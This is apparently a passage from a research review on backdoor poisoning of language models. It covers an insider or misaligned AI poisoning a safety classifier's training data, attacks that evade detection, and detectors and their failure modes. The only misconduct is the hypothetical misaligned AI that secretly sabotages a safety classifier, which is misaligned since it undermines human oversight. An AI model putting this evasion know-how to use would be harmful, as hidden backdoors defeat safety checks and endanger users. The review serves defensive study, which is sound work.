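Some side effects appear only under attack. Bowers, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Fine-tuning Datasets of Constitutional Classifiers*, studied classifiers that screen requests to an AI system and flag harmful ones. Developers train these classifiers on examples generated from a written set of rules about what to block. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, considered an attacker who can edit the training data, either an insider or a misaligned AI. The attacker wants the classifier to pass the developer's tests but let harmful requests through when they contain a secret phrase.

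Researchers trained Qwen3 8B to detect requests related to biological harm, using about 8,000, 16,500 or 33,000 examples. At each size, 32 poisoned examples were enough to make the backdoor work almost every time. The trigger was a made-up debugging command with a password. It resembled a prompt injection because it gave the classifier an apparent reason not to flag the request.

The researchers then measured how many harmful requests got past the classifiers without the trigger. They set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests, which kept a classifier from looking better just because it flagged more of everything. The backdoored and unpoisoned classifiers showed no clear difference on plain harmful requests. But when the researchers wrapped the requests in misleading text, such as a claim that a safety system had already approved them, the backdoored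 classifiers missed more than the unpoisoned ones.

This is much like the false activation in ProAttack. The classifier had learned to ignore harmful content after one official-sounding message, and this behavior apparently generalized to other official-sounding messages, though not to requests without one. A developer who reported a single average over all types of attack could easily overlook the drop in detection.

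The loss often shrank when the training data included ordinary prompt injections. Bowers and colleagues added them to 1% of the harmful examples and 1% of the harmless ones, with correct labels. The backdoor still needed only about 32 poisoned examples, and with the full training set, the classifier often resisted wrapped attacks as well as an unpoisoned one did. A developer who includes prompt injections for good reasons may therefore remove a sign that could have exposed the backdoor. The researchers note that the effect was unreliable, and they doubt that it would occur with a trigger that looked less like a prompt injection.

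Adding near-misses also often restored the classifier's resistance to wrapped attacks, though again unreliably. Near-misses are harmful examples that contain an altered version of the trigger and are correctly labelled as harmful. The researchers added one for every poisoned example. With these additions, the backdoor needed 256 poisoned examples instead of 32, plus the 256 near-misses.

Bowers and colleagues say that near-miss training makes the poison slightly more likely to be caught, but the increase could be large. If a developer read 200 random examples from the largest training set, the chance of seeing at least one poisoned example would rise from about 18% to 78%. The poisoned examples would also be easy to recognise, because each is a harmful request with a strange command, labelled harmless. Near-miss training can therefore make a backdoor easier to find in the training data, even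 though it can make it harder to detect by testing the classifier.

The researchers repeated part of the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the data for one of Anthropic's internal classifiers, adding as many near-misses as poisoned examples. With 32 poisoned examples, the backdoor worked on 67 of 100 test requests, and with 128 it worked on all of them. Neither classifier became much worse at stopping other attacks. The researchers trained only one classifier for each amount of poison, so normal variation between training runs could have hidden a small loss.

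The study compared unpoisoned classifiers with classifiers whose backdoors already worked, so it does not establish that a stronger backdoor reduces a classifier's resistance to attacks more than a weaker one does. It also used fixed sets of attacks, whereas human testers (red-teamers) adapt their attempts when something nearly works and might find a weakness that the fixed sets missed. Bowers and colleagues nevertheless conclude that an insider could probably poison a classifier without red-teamers noticing, and they recommend restricting who can edit the training data.

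## When a stronger backdoor is no easier to detect

Users and testers discover a backdoor through its wrong answers. A defender can also run a detector, a program that examines a model, its answers or its training data for signs of a backdoor. A stronger backdoor changes the model more, and some detectors find it more easily. Others work best on backdoors of moderate strength, or respond to something other than strength, such as how widely the backdoor activates.

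### Training harder or more gently than usual

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested the idea by varying training intensity. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base using two datasets, SST-2 (film reviews) and HSOL (posts labelled for hate speech). The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual sentence structure. For each combination of dataset and trigger, they trained at three intensities. Moderate training was similar to that in standard benchmarks, conservative training did little more than make the backdoor work, and aggressive training continued well past that point.

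The attack success rate was 74% to 91% after conservative training and 75% to 98% after moderate training. Aggressive training raised it to 100% in five of the six combinations of dataset and trigger. Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% at all three training intensities, so it did not show which one had been used.

They then ran three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS use trigger inversion, searching a model for an input that behaves like a planted trigger. The third, Meta Classifier, was trained on 100 models, half of them backdoored, to recognise a backdoor from simple statistics of the weights in each layer. On a standard benchmark of 140 models, PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored ones and the other two detected 69% each.

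Yan and colleagues tested three detectors on three triggers and two datasets, which gives 18 comparisons. They report that both conservative and aggressive training made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of them, though their wording leaves open whether the 12 were the same for both. Meta Classifier's detection rate on HSOL fell from 100% to 0%. Aggressive training worked better against DBS and Meta Classifier, and conservative training worked better against PICCOLO. The count of 12 may understate the problem, because PICCOLO already missed almost every moderately trained model on SST-2, which left little room for its detection rate to fall in three of the comparisons.

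The results for conservative training fit the original idea, since a weaker backdoor was harder to find. The results for aggressive training contradict it.

### Why both extremes are hard to detect

Trigger inversion searches for an input that gives a low loss on the attacker's label. In a case study of the sentence trigger, the loss at the true trigger was about 0.6 after moderate training and 5.0 after conservative training. A search could reach the true trigger in the conservatively trained model and still reject it because its loss was too high to look like a backdoor.

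The exact figures are doubtful. In a task with two classes, the loss on an input is below 0.7 when the attack succeeds, so an average loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with an ASR of at least 74%. The paper's text and figure also name different datasets for this analysis. The direction of the difference makes sense, but its size may be unreliable.

Aggressive training causes a different problem. The search follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the candidate input reduces the loss fastest. In the aggressively trained model, the loss was almost flat over a large area around the trigger, so the gradient did not point towards the trigger.

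A simple formula shows how a very strong backdoor could be so hard to find. Suppose an input at distance d from the trigger raises the model's score for the attacker's answer by

A × e^(−d² / 2σ²)

where A is the backdoor's strength at the trigger itself and σ is how widely its effect spreads. For a search that starts at a distance of 3, the slope is 0.033A when σ is 1. Doubling A doubles the slope, but halving σ divides it by about 180,000. Extra strength at the trigger is therefore little help to the search if the effect has also become narrower.

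Yan and colleagues expected aggressive training to narrow the backdoor in this way, so that only the exact trigger would activate it. But in the toy model of false activation, a stronger link spread to similar prompts, as it apparently did in Xie and colleagues' tests of ProAttack. Yan and colleagues did not measure the false trigger rate, so their results do not show whether the aggressively trained models ignored similar inputs.

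Meta Classifier failed for another reason, even though aggressive training moved the weights much further from those of a clean model. The classifier had learned from models trained at ordinary intensities, and its features for the aggressively trained ones looked quite different. Yan and colleagues suggest training such classifiers on models trained at varied intensities, though they did not test this.

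The study covers one small model and only attacks that change labels. Its main experiments report detection rates only for backdoored models, so they do not show how often the detectors would wrongly flag a clean model trained just as aggressively.

### Other detectors respond differently

Several detectors do better as the backdoor gets stronger. *ConfGuard* (2025) looks for answers that a model writes with unusual confidence. On a question-answering dataset, its detection rate rose with the poisoning rate, approached 100% when 15% of the data was poisoned, and hardly improved after that. *EntropyScan* (2026), a detector for models that handle both images and text, was tested at eight poisoning rates from 0.14% to 5.71% and worked best when the attack success rate was high.

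*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) followed language models through training instead. It scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen triggered input as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Once a model had learned a simple trigger well, the paper's own method and several that examine internal representations all scored above 0.94.

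*PoTS* (2025) found almost no relationship between a backdoor's strength and how easily it was detected. Its method checks the training steps that a developer claims to have run. Raising the poisoning rate from 10% to 25% increased the attack success rate (ASR) on one Llama model from 56% to 88%, but detection rates stayed much the same across poisoning rates. Detection depended more on the number of training steps between checks.

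In at least one case, detection got much worse as the model finished learning the backdoor. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) studied models that reason in vectors instead of words. One detector used the direction in which the model's internal representations varied most. On a set of logic questions with two possible answers, its AUC fell from 0.992 when the model had partly learned the backdoor to 0.587 when it had learned it fully. By then, the direction of greatest variation separated the two ordinary answers instead of separating triggered inputs from clean ones.

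The model still contained evidence of the backdoor, but the first detector failed because it looked at the wrong feature. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples of triggered inputs had an AUC of 1.0, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. A defender who does not know the trigger has no such examples, but another method that did not need them reached an AUC of 0.985.

### Narrow and broad backdoors

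Lelle addressed the problem by using two statistics, one for backdoors that respond to a narrow range of inputs and one for those that respond to many. The subject was the same set of poisoned LoRA adapters for recognising prompt injections. The detector adds each of a set of phrases, called probes, to known injections and measures how often the adapter then calls them harmless. It calculates

mean = average success rate over all probes

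gap = highest success rate of any probe − mean

Suppose there are 20 probes. If one succeeds 80% of the time and the rest never do, the mean success rate is 4%, and the gap between the highest rate and the mean is 76 percentage points. If all 20 succeed 80% of the time, the mean is 80% and the gap is zero. The gap can therefore shrink as a backdoor becomes broader, so the detector also needs the mean.

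The table shows single adapters trained with different numbers of poisoned examples. The first set of 20 probes left out the trigger but included five phrases that resembled it. The second set had 15 probes, none of which resembled the trigger.

| Poisoned examples | ASR | Gap, some similar probes | Mean, some similar probes | Gap, no similar probes | Mean, no similar probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
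| 0 | 0% | 1.5 points | 0.2% | 0 points | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 1.6 points | 0.1% | 1.6 points | 0.1% |
| 15 | 25% | 22.2 points | 6.1% | 6.6 points | 3.4% |
| 20 | 53% | 44.8 points | 6.8% | 5.4 points | 1.2% |
| 25 | 100% | 71.8 points | 26.5% | 31.8 points | 6.6% |
| 50 | 100% | 71.1 points | 28.9% | 27.7 points | 7.3% |

Detection broadly follows the ASR when the probes are similar. Without similar probes, both detection statistics fell between 15 and 20 poisoned examples, even though the ASR doubled. These are single training runs, so the fall could be due to chance, but in these runs a defender would have had slightly less reason to suspect the stronger backdoor.

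Lelle set the detector's thresholds using 34 adapters, four clean and 30 trained with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. With similar probes, the gap and the mean each separated the two groups perfectly. Without similar probes, the AUC was 0.91 for the gap and 0.93 for the mean. At thresholds that flagged none of the clean adapters, the gap caught 25 of the 30 poisoned ones (83%), the mean caught 26 (87%), and three escaped both.

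Every missed adapter had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, too few to make the backdoor reliable, so the stronger backdoors were easier to detect in this test. The absence of false alarms is weak evidence, because Lelle chose the thresholds using the same four clean adapters. Even in a fresh test, no false alarms among four clean adapters would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 53%.

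The result was very different for the longer trigger made of common words. Lelle tested three adapters with this trigger, each trained with 25 poisoned examples, using no probes similar to the trigger. The gap was useless because a clean adapter scored higher than two of the three poisoned ones. The mean fell as ASR rose, from 1.9% at an ASR of 72% to 1.4% at 82% and 0.8% at 90%, compared with 0.4% for the clean adapter. Three adapters are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a high ASR does not guarantee a high score.

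One backdoor responded to a wider range of text than the other. Its trigger was a citation of a technical document, and with 25 poisoned examples the adapter also responded to other citations of the same kind 92% of the time. The second backdoor responded to small variations of its own phrase and almost nothing else. Lelle suggests that this is because only the first trigger contained a rare, distinctive word that the model could learn to respond to.

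The choice of model also mattered. When trained on the same data with the first trigger, Llama 3.2 1B learned to respond to a common word at the start of the phrase instead of the rare one. Several of the supposedly dissimilar probes began with that word, so they easily detected the backdoor. A defender cannot easily predict which probes a model will treat as similar to the trigger.

Lelle also tried to detect the backdoors from the adapters' weights, without running the model. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, where the backdoors were weak, a measure of how unevenly training had changed different parts of the model separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the clean ones. On the 7-billion-parameter version, the backdoors were strong, with an average ASR already at 96% with 15 poisoned examples, but the measure's AUC was only about 0.65. The poison affected the measure less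 than the random starting values did.

### A stronger poison that may be harder to filter

The detectors discussed so far examine finished models or the training process. A defender can also screen the training data, but an attacker can change how the poison is written, which can affect both its strength and how easily a filter finds it.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that poisons the web text on which a model first learns language. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3 from scratch on 100 billion tokens, up to 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model on only clean data to act as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program controlled by the attacker.

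They compared two kinds of poison: sample conversations in which an agent encountered the trigger and ran the attacker's command, and ordinary prose, such as technical notes, that presented the link between the trigger and the command as fact. The more effective trigger was a type of file path that could appear naturally in a user's request.

With this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts when the poison was prose, and on 3.2% when it was sample conversations. Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any attempt contained the command. This is a reasonable measure for an agent that many people use, but it is much looser than the usual ASR. The 92.7% implies that at least about 8% of individual attempts succeeded, and the share could be much higher.

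The backdoor also rarely activated without its trigger. The poisoned agents produced the command in 0.0% of attempts on benign command-line prompts, and in at most 0.06% on versions of some test tasks with the trigger removed. General test scores did not reveal the poisoning either. Before they became agents, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on these tests, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one.

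Hu and colleagues argue that the prose is harder to filter because it lacks the chat transcript formatting that a filter could detect. They suggest it is also more effective because it teaches the model a supposed fact, which later training does not correct. Sample conversations teach a way of responding, which training on clean conversations can overwrite.

The main results support the claim about strength, but only argument supports the claim about filtering, with no reported test of any filter. The prose states the rule openly, so a reader who found one of the documents might recognise it as suspicious. The documents also point to the same web address, and a poisoning rate of 0.1% would have meant about 500,000 documents. A filter that counted unfamiliar addresses next to download commands might find them.

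The comparison also held the amount of poison constant. It suggests that an attacker can make a backdoor both stronger and stealthier by choosing a different kind of poison, but it is not evidence that adding more of the same kind would leave detection unchanged.

### When hiding a backdoor weakens it

Some attempts to hide a backdoor weaken it. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for backdoors in general-purpose models, such as those planted by the BToP attack, which ties each trigger to a fixed vector. The detector searches for the vectors instead of the trigger words. In tests on 960 models, half of them backdoored, it classified 92.8% correctly.

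The researchers then tested attackers who knew how the detector worked. In one test, the attacker added a training penalty that made the model's internal outputs for triggered inputs more varied, so they no longer clustered around one vector. The table shows results for one attack on RoBERTa-base as the penalty increased. Accuracy and success rates are for classifying news topics.

| Clean accuracy | ASR | Triggered inputs given the label tied to that trigger | Backdoored models detected |
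|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 90% | 99% | 97% | 100% |
| 89% | 78% | 38% | 50% |
| 88% | 41% | 18% | 3% |
| 85% | 21% | 10% | 0% |

Detection and attack success fell together because both depended on triggered inputs clustering around one vector. Scattering those inputs removes the consistent pattern that the detector picks up and the classifier responds to.

Despite the trade-off, the penalty in the third row halved the detection rate while lowering the ASR by only 22 percentage points. An attacker who wanted any wrong answer might accept that drop, but one who needed a specific answer would lose most of the attack's value. A second kind of penalty had a similar effect on this attack. On BToP, even the largest penalty tested left the ASR at 84% and the detection rate at 77%.

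Wei and colleagues also tried triggers made from frequent words, which they thought might be harder to detect because such words also appear in clean text. The detection rate for these triggers was at least 93% on all four models tested. On the largest model, rare-word triggers were harder to detect, at 77%. Using ordinary words does not help a trigger evade a detector that ignores the trigger's wording.

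*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a parallel in models that generate text by filling in masked words. Its detector measures how strongly part of the input affects the model's first predictions. When an attacker trained a model to reduce this effect, the backdoor also disappeared.

Other detectors measure properties that a backdoor doesn't need. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* cites earlier work in which attackers evaded detectors that examine internal representations by training the model to represent triggered and clean inputs similarly. The paper's own method, which measures something else, was still nearly perfect on a model trained this way.

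The same distinction helps explain Yan and colleagues' results. A trigger inversion search needs a gradient that leads to the trigger, but the attacker does not, because they already know the trigger. Aggressive training could therefore remove the gradient and still raise the ASR to 100%.

### What the undetectability theorems prove

In theory, a backdoor can work every time and still escape every practical detector. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A detector with unlimited computing time might still succeed.

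Their first construction applies to any classifier and assumes that the defender can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to the model. If the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. If the signature scheme is secure, more testing does not help, because the defender would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ.

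The second construction remains undetectable even if the defender can read the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only two simple kinds of model. One uses random Fourier features, which are fixed random transformations of the input, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer of random features. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with its random numbers. To tell these from genuine random numbers, a detector would have to solve a problem that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The problem is continuous learning with errors for the Fourier features and sparse principal component analysis for the neural network. Both involve finding a hidden pattern in data that looks random.

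In both constructions, the attacker can change the answer to any input with a small edit. The backdoor is as strong as possible, yet no efficient detector can find it, so stronger backdoors are not always easier to detect.

The theorems prove that such backdoors exist, but not that the backdoors attackers plant in practice have the same property. The attacker must be able to alter the finished model or control the randomness of its training, which someone who only contributes data cannot do. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that data poisoning would probably be detectable, because existing statistical tests of internal representations can expose it. The proof for defenders who can read the weights also does not cover transformers, the architecture modern language models use.

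The triggers must also be extremely rare in ordinary data, or a normal accuracy test would include some of them and reveal the wrong answers. A digital signature meets this condition, but a common task prompt like ProAttack's may not.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on what an attacker can achieve by poisoning labels. Kaneko treats a backdoor as a rule for which inputs count as triggers. The attacker trains a model on labelled examples to learn this rule. A defender with as many labelled examples can use the same training procedure to get a model that also recognises the triggers, so the attacker's model cannot learn a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

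Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with the proof. Kaneko used two rules, each based on a secret key. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together as the number of examples increased. When the rule was designed to be too hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

This result does not cover ProAttack, because that attack leaves the labels correct. It also does not cover backdoors written directly into a model's weights, such as the one by Draguns and colleagues, cited by Kaneko, that hides a secret key there. The defender needs full access to the model and labelled examples of triggered inputs, which might come from adversarial testing or an earlier attack. Without them, the proof does not provide a way to discover that a model has a backdoor.

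## Detection from training data and model answers

Many defenders cannot inspect a model's internals, but those who train a model on collected data can read that data, and those who use a model through an online service can read the requests and answers. Several detectors need only this kind of access. Each one measures a particular signal, such as odd wording or unusual confidence. It can catch a backdoor like ProAttack, whose trigger is an ordinary task prompt, only if such a prompt produces that signal.

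### Words that don't belong

ONION, published in 2021, looks for words that make a text harder to predict. It deletes each word in turn and calculates

suspicion score = perplexity of the whole text − perplexity without the word

ONION then removes every word whose score is above a threshold. In the earlier example of a ten-word review, a nonsense word raised the perplexity from 50 to 123, so its score would be 73. Deleting a word from a sensible question usually makes the rest harder to predict, which gives the word a score below zero. ONION is therefore unlikely to remove a fluent trigger.

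The measured results mostly follow this pattern. In *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024), ONION cut the ASR of a rare-word backdoor in LLaMA to between 11% and 28%, depending on the training method. When the trigger was a whole sentence, the ASR stayed between 91% and 99%. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) tested a trigger that adds no odd words, and its ASR was still at least 93% on every model and dataset after ONION filtered the inputs. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a study of models that write code for hardware, found that ONION works better on short prompts, where the trigger makes up more of the text.

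A cruder check compares the perplexity of a whole request with what is normal for clean requests. *ConfGuard* used this as a baseline against five backdoors in a Llama model. On one set of commonsense questions, the check caught an average of 89% of the triggered requests but also flagged 53% of the clean ones, more false alarms than most operators could accept.

### Rewriting the input

Another approach rewrites every input to try to destroy the trigger. Back-translation translates the text into another language, such as Chinese, and back into English. Syntactic paraphrasing, often called SCPD, rewrites the text to fit a fixed sentence structure. Neither method has to identify the trigger, but both can damage the text the model is supposed to evaluate.

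Zhao and colleagues tried ONION and syntactic paraphrasing on ProAttack. Each cell in the table gives the clean accuracy followed by the ASR.

| Dataset | Version of BERT | No defence | ONION | Syntactic paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | Smaller | 91.7% / 100% | 89.2% / 75.0% | 75.5% / 41.2% |
| SST-2 | Larger | 93.0% / 99.9% | 91.9% / 81.4% | 77.2% / 31.9% |
| OLID (offensive posts) | Smaller | 84.5% / 100% | 84.3% / 97.5% | 74.0% / 98.9% |
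| OLID | Larger | 84.6% / 100% | 83.1% / 99.6% | 74.1% / 98.7% |
| AG's News (news topics) | Smaller | 93.6% / 99.5% | 93.3% / 97.2% | 78.4% / 38.8% |
| AG's News | Larger | 93.8% / 99.0% | 92.9% / 54.8% | 79.5% / 21.2% |

ONION lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points, but it left the ASR at 75% or more in five of the six cases. It still had some effect, which is surprising because the trigger is fluent. Perhaps it deleted a few words of the prompt anyway. That would often fail to stop the attack, because shortened versions of the trigger also activate ProAttack's backdoor.

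Paraphrasing weakened the backdoor much more on SST-2 and AG's News than on OLID, where it had almost no effect. The effect of paraphrasing on SST-2 is even larger than the table suggests. With paraphrasing, the larger BERT misclassified about 23% of ordinary reviews. If its errors were equally common in both directions, it would have called about 23% of negative reviews positive without any backdoor, so the trigger accounts for only about nine points of the remaining 31.9% attack success rate. But paraphrasing also lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 16 points across the six cases, and a sentiment classifier that is wrong on nearly one review in four is not much use.

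Help Net Security reports that the journal version of the ProAttack paper also tested back-translation, which likewise failed to stop the attack consistently across datasets. According to NTU, 97% to 100% of ProAttack's manipulations bypassed detection in one scenario and 21% to 85% in another. These figures appear to be attack success rates after a defence was applied, like those in the table. They do not measure how often a detector would miss a triggered request or flag an innocent one.

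### Prompts that always come with the same label

Checking the labels in the training data does not expose ProAttack, because all of its labels are correct. According to *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems*, clean-label attacks survive data cleaning and manual relabelling better than attacks that change labels. But they often need more poisoned examples, which leave more evidence of other kinds.

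That evidence is the link between the prompt and the label. A model can learn the backdoor only because the trigger predicts the attacker's answer in the training data, and anyone who has the data can measure how well it does so. Suppose a prompt appears n times and a share q of those examples have a given label. If the label makes up a share e of the whole dataset, then

z = (q − e) / √(e(1 − e) / n)

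The z-score is the gap between the observed and expected shares, divided by the amount the observed share would typically vary if prompts and labels were unrelated. The formula does not depend on whether the labels are correct, so in principle it applies to both clean-label and dirty-label poison.

With two classes of equal size, e is 0.5. If every use of the prompt falls in one class, q is 1 and the z-score formula reduces to √n. In the earlier example, the attacker put the trigger prompt on 50 positive reviews, which gives a z-score of 7.1. The chance that 50 randomly chosen reviews would all be positive is less than one in a quadrillion. With six uses, the z-score is only 2.4, and six randomly chosen reviews would all be positive 1.6% of the time.

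A result that happens 1.6% of the time by chance is close to worthless in a dataset with hundreds of prompts, though it might justify a closer look in a dataset with two. Among 300 innocent prompts with six uses each, a defender should expect about five to appear only on positive reviews and another five only on negative ones. To keep the chance of any such false alarm below 1%, the defender would have to ignore every prompt with fewer than 16 uses.

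### How the amount of poison affects the test

If the poisoning rate is p and the dataset has N examples, the trigger prompt appears pN times and its z-score is √(pN). In a dataset of 1,000 reviews, a poisoning rate of 5% gives the 7.1 above and a rate of 0.6% gives the 2.4. Giving the poison more weight by adding examples therefore makes the backdoor easier for this detector to find. An attack that needs ten times as many examples because its labels are correct has a z-score about 3.2 times as high. Multiplying the loss on each poisoned example would strengthen the backdoor without changing the z-score.

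Large datasets hide an attack less well than one might expect, because the number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly grows with the dataset. The 50 to 90 poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues needed for GPT-3.5 would give a z-score between 7 and 9.5 in a balanced two-class task of any size. A larger dataset may contain more prompts to check, which calls for a higher threshold, but a prompt that appears 50 times, always in the same class, would still stand out among millions.

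The test is weakest when a few examples are enough to plant the backdoor, as in ProAttack's experiments with 32 training reviews. But a dataset that small has few prompts, so the defender can read all of them.

Innocent uses of the trigger prompt make the backdoor harder to detect but also weaken it, because the detector and the backdoor both depend on the association between the prompt and the label. Suppose other contributors have put the prompt on 450 reviews, split evenly between the classes. Together with the 50 poisoned ones, 275 of the 500 reviews with that prompt are positive, and the z-score falls to 2.2. But the prompt now predicts a positive label only 55% of the time, so relying on it does little to improve the model's predictions.

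A high z-score can have an innocent cause. For example, a contributor who collected only complaints and wrapped them all in a home-made template would produce the same pattern as a poisoned prompt. If the prompts are separate from the texts, whoever trains the model can, without knowing the cause, replace every prompt with one assigned at random, which removes any link between prompt and label. This would not work on a trigger that is part of the text itself, such as a writing style.

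### Results for the association test

He, Xu and colleagues (2023) used this z-score as a filter in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*. A spurious correlation is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the task. They scored every word in the dataset, then discarded examples that contained a word with an extreme score (about 18 standard deviations or more from the mean) and had the label associated with that word. A variant did the same for pieces of sentence structure. Neither version required a trained model or data known to be clean.

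In tests on four datasets with a poisoning rate of 20%, the word-based filter removed every example with a rare-word or inserted-sentence trigger. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the filter missed between 0.5% and 1.2% of the poisoned examples on three datasets and 26% on AG News. It also removed some clean examples, ranging from almost none in some tests to 26.5% in the worst, although accuracy barely fell.

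ONION did badly in the same comparison. He and colleagues used it to clean the training data instead of incoming requests, and even the rare-word backdoor kept an ASR of at least 99.8%. A filter for training data has to be very thorough, because the model can learn from whatever poison is left. On AG News, combining the word and structure filters removed 93% of the poison, but more than 1,500 poisoned examples remained and the backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time.

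With less poison, the results were uneven. This table shows the word-based filter against the sentence-structure trigger on SST-2.

| Poisoning rate | Poison missed | Clean examples discarded | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.1% | 18.7% | 75.6% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 91.1% | 20.8% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2.9% | 93.4% | 23.9% |
| 20% | 1.2% | 26.5% | 95.9% | 37.3% |

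A clean model gave the attacker's answer on 16.9% of these inputs, so the filter had removed nearly all of the backdoor's effect at a 5% poisoning rate. At 1%, it missed a sixth of the poisoned examples, but only 0.4% of them on QNLI, a dataset of questions paired with sentences. A defender therefore can't assume from the poisoning rate alone that filtering will work, or that it isn't worth trying.

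All three attacks changed the labels, and none used a task prompt as the trigger. In ProAttack's data with 1,000 poisoned film reviews, the whole trigger prompt would probably stand out clearly, with a z-score of about 32 if the classes are equal. Counting single words could miss it, since the trigger prompt may share most of its words with the prompt on the clean examples. Near-misses (similar prompts on correctly labelled examples) further lower the z-scores of the words they share with the trigger. In the earlier example with 50 poisoned reviews and 50 near-misses, those words have a z-score of 5, while the complete trigger prompt has 7.1. Counting whole prompts as well as words is therefore a better way to look for a backdoor like ProAttack.

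He and colleagues did not test triggers based on writing style, and say that defenders may need new features for them. The method also does not carry over directly to models that write free text, because there are no labels to count. A defender would first have to label the answers, for example by whether they are favourable or contain the same link. According to the review *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), only a few studies have treated poisoning as a spurious correlation, although methods for reducing such correlations might help when triggers are varied and hard to see.

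### Asking again with a different prompt

A defender without the training data can test the model through its answers. One simple test is to reword the prompt, keep the input the same and check whether the answer changes. If the model labels a review positive when the prompt is a question and negative when it is an instruction, the prompt's wording is affecting the answer more than it should.

Comparing a model's answers before and after rewording the prompt works well when a backdoor responds only to its exact trigger, because almost any rewording deactivates it. The comparison can fail when the backdoor also responds to other wordings. In Xie and colleagues' tests of ProAttack, replacing the trigger question with an instruction would have changed the backdoored model's answer for only about 3% of negative reviews. Dropping the first word of the same question must have changed at least 4.8%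 of the clean model's answers. The backdoored model would look more consistent because it usually gives the same wrong answer to both wordings.

The same thing happens in larger models. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* examined an attack on code models whose trigger is an ordinary English word. Paraphrasing the request often replaced the word with a synonym. On one benchmark, the attack success rate after paraphrasing was 14% for CodeLlama, 32% for DeepSeek-Coder and 61% for Qwen2.5-Coder. A tester who paraphrased requests and looked for changed answers would have the most trouble with Qwen2.5-Coder, which had learned the broadest version of the trigger.

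A tester can get around this in two ways when the trigger is broad. A tester who knows the correct answers can count a wrong answer against the model whether or not rewording the prompt changes it. The tester could also try a prompt with very different wording. The model behaves normally with the prompt that ProAttack puts on its clean examples, so switching from the trigger to that prompt would change the answer on roughly nine in ten negative reviews. But the tester does not know which wordings are different enough from the trigger.

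The tester can avoid that problem by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the input. A sound classifier would call all of 20 reviews drawn at random from a balanced collection positive about once in a million tries, while a model responding to ProAttack's trigger would do so almost every time. The reviews don't need labels, but the tester has to try the trigger prompt or something close to it. This is easy for an operator with five templates and infeasible for a service that accepts any wording. Lelle's probe statistics for adapters are based on similar reasoning and have the same weakness when none of the probes resembles the trigger.

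### Masking or disturbing the input

Other tests change small parts of an input and measure how the model's response changes. MDP, a 2023 detector for models trained on a few examples, does this by hiding different parts of a text. Hiding the trigger should sharply change a poisoned model's response, while hiding a few words of an ordinary review should change it less. *SCOUT* (2025) compared MDP with other defences. SCOUT's own method removes one token at a time and measures how far the score for the suspected target label falls, so it needs the model's scores as well as its answers.

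Unlike ONION, *SCOUT* flags a word as suspicious based on its effect on the answer, however natural the word looks. That makes it better suited to detecting triggers that fit their context. The researchers report that it detected three new attacks of this kind, as well as triggers based on rare words, inserted sentences, sentence structures and styles. A task prompt used as a trigger could still be hard to detect by removing one word at a time. ProAttack's backdoor works almost as well with a middle word of its trigger missing, so removing single words might have little effect on the answer. Hiding the whole prompt would have a larger effect, but it might also change the answers to clean inputs if the model is normally given a prompt.

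STRIP relies on the opposite signal. It flags an input if the answers stay unusually steady across many altered versions of it, on the theory that a trigger overrides everything else in the text. In *DUP*, Hu, Ding and colleagues tested STRIP on four models and three datasets, using a rare word, a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a biblical style as triggers. Its average AUC was 52.9%, where 50% is guessing. It flagged triggered inputs only slightly more often than clean ones, about 15% compared with 12%.

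STRIP failed even when the trigger was a rare word, so the naturalness of the triggers doesn't explain its failure. On SST-2, its AUC was between 52% and 55% for the rare word and between 50% and 54% for the other three triggers. Hu and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 20%, so too little poisoning doesn't explain the failure either. The disturbances may have often broken the trigger along with the rest of the text. None of the four triggers was a task prompt, but a test that cannot detect a rare word is unlikely to detect a task prompt.

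### Unusual confidence in the answer

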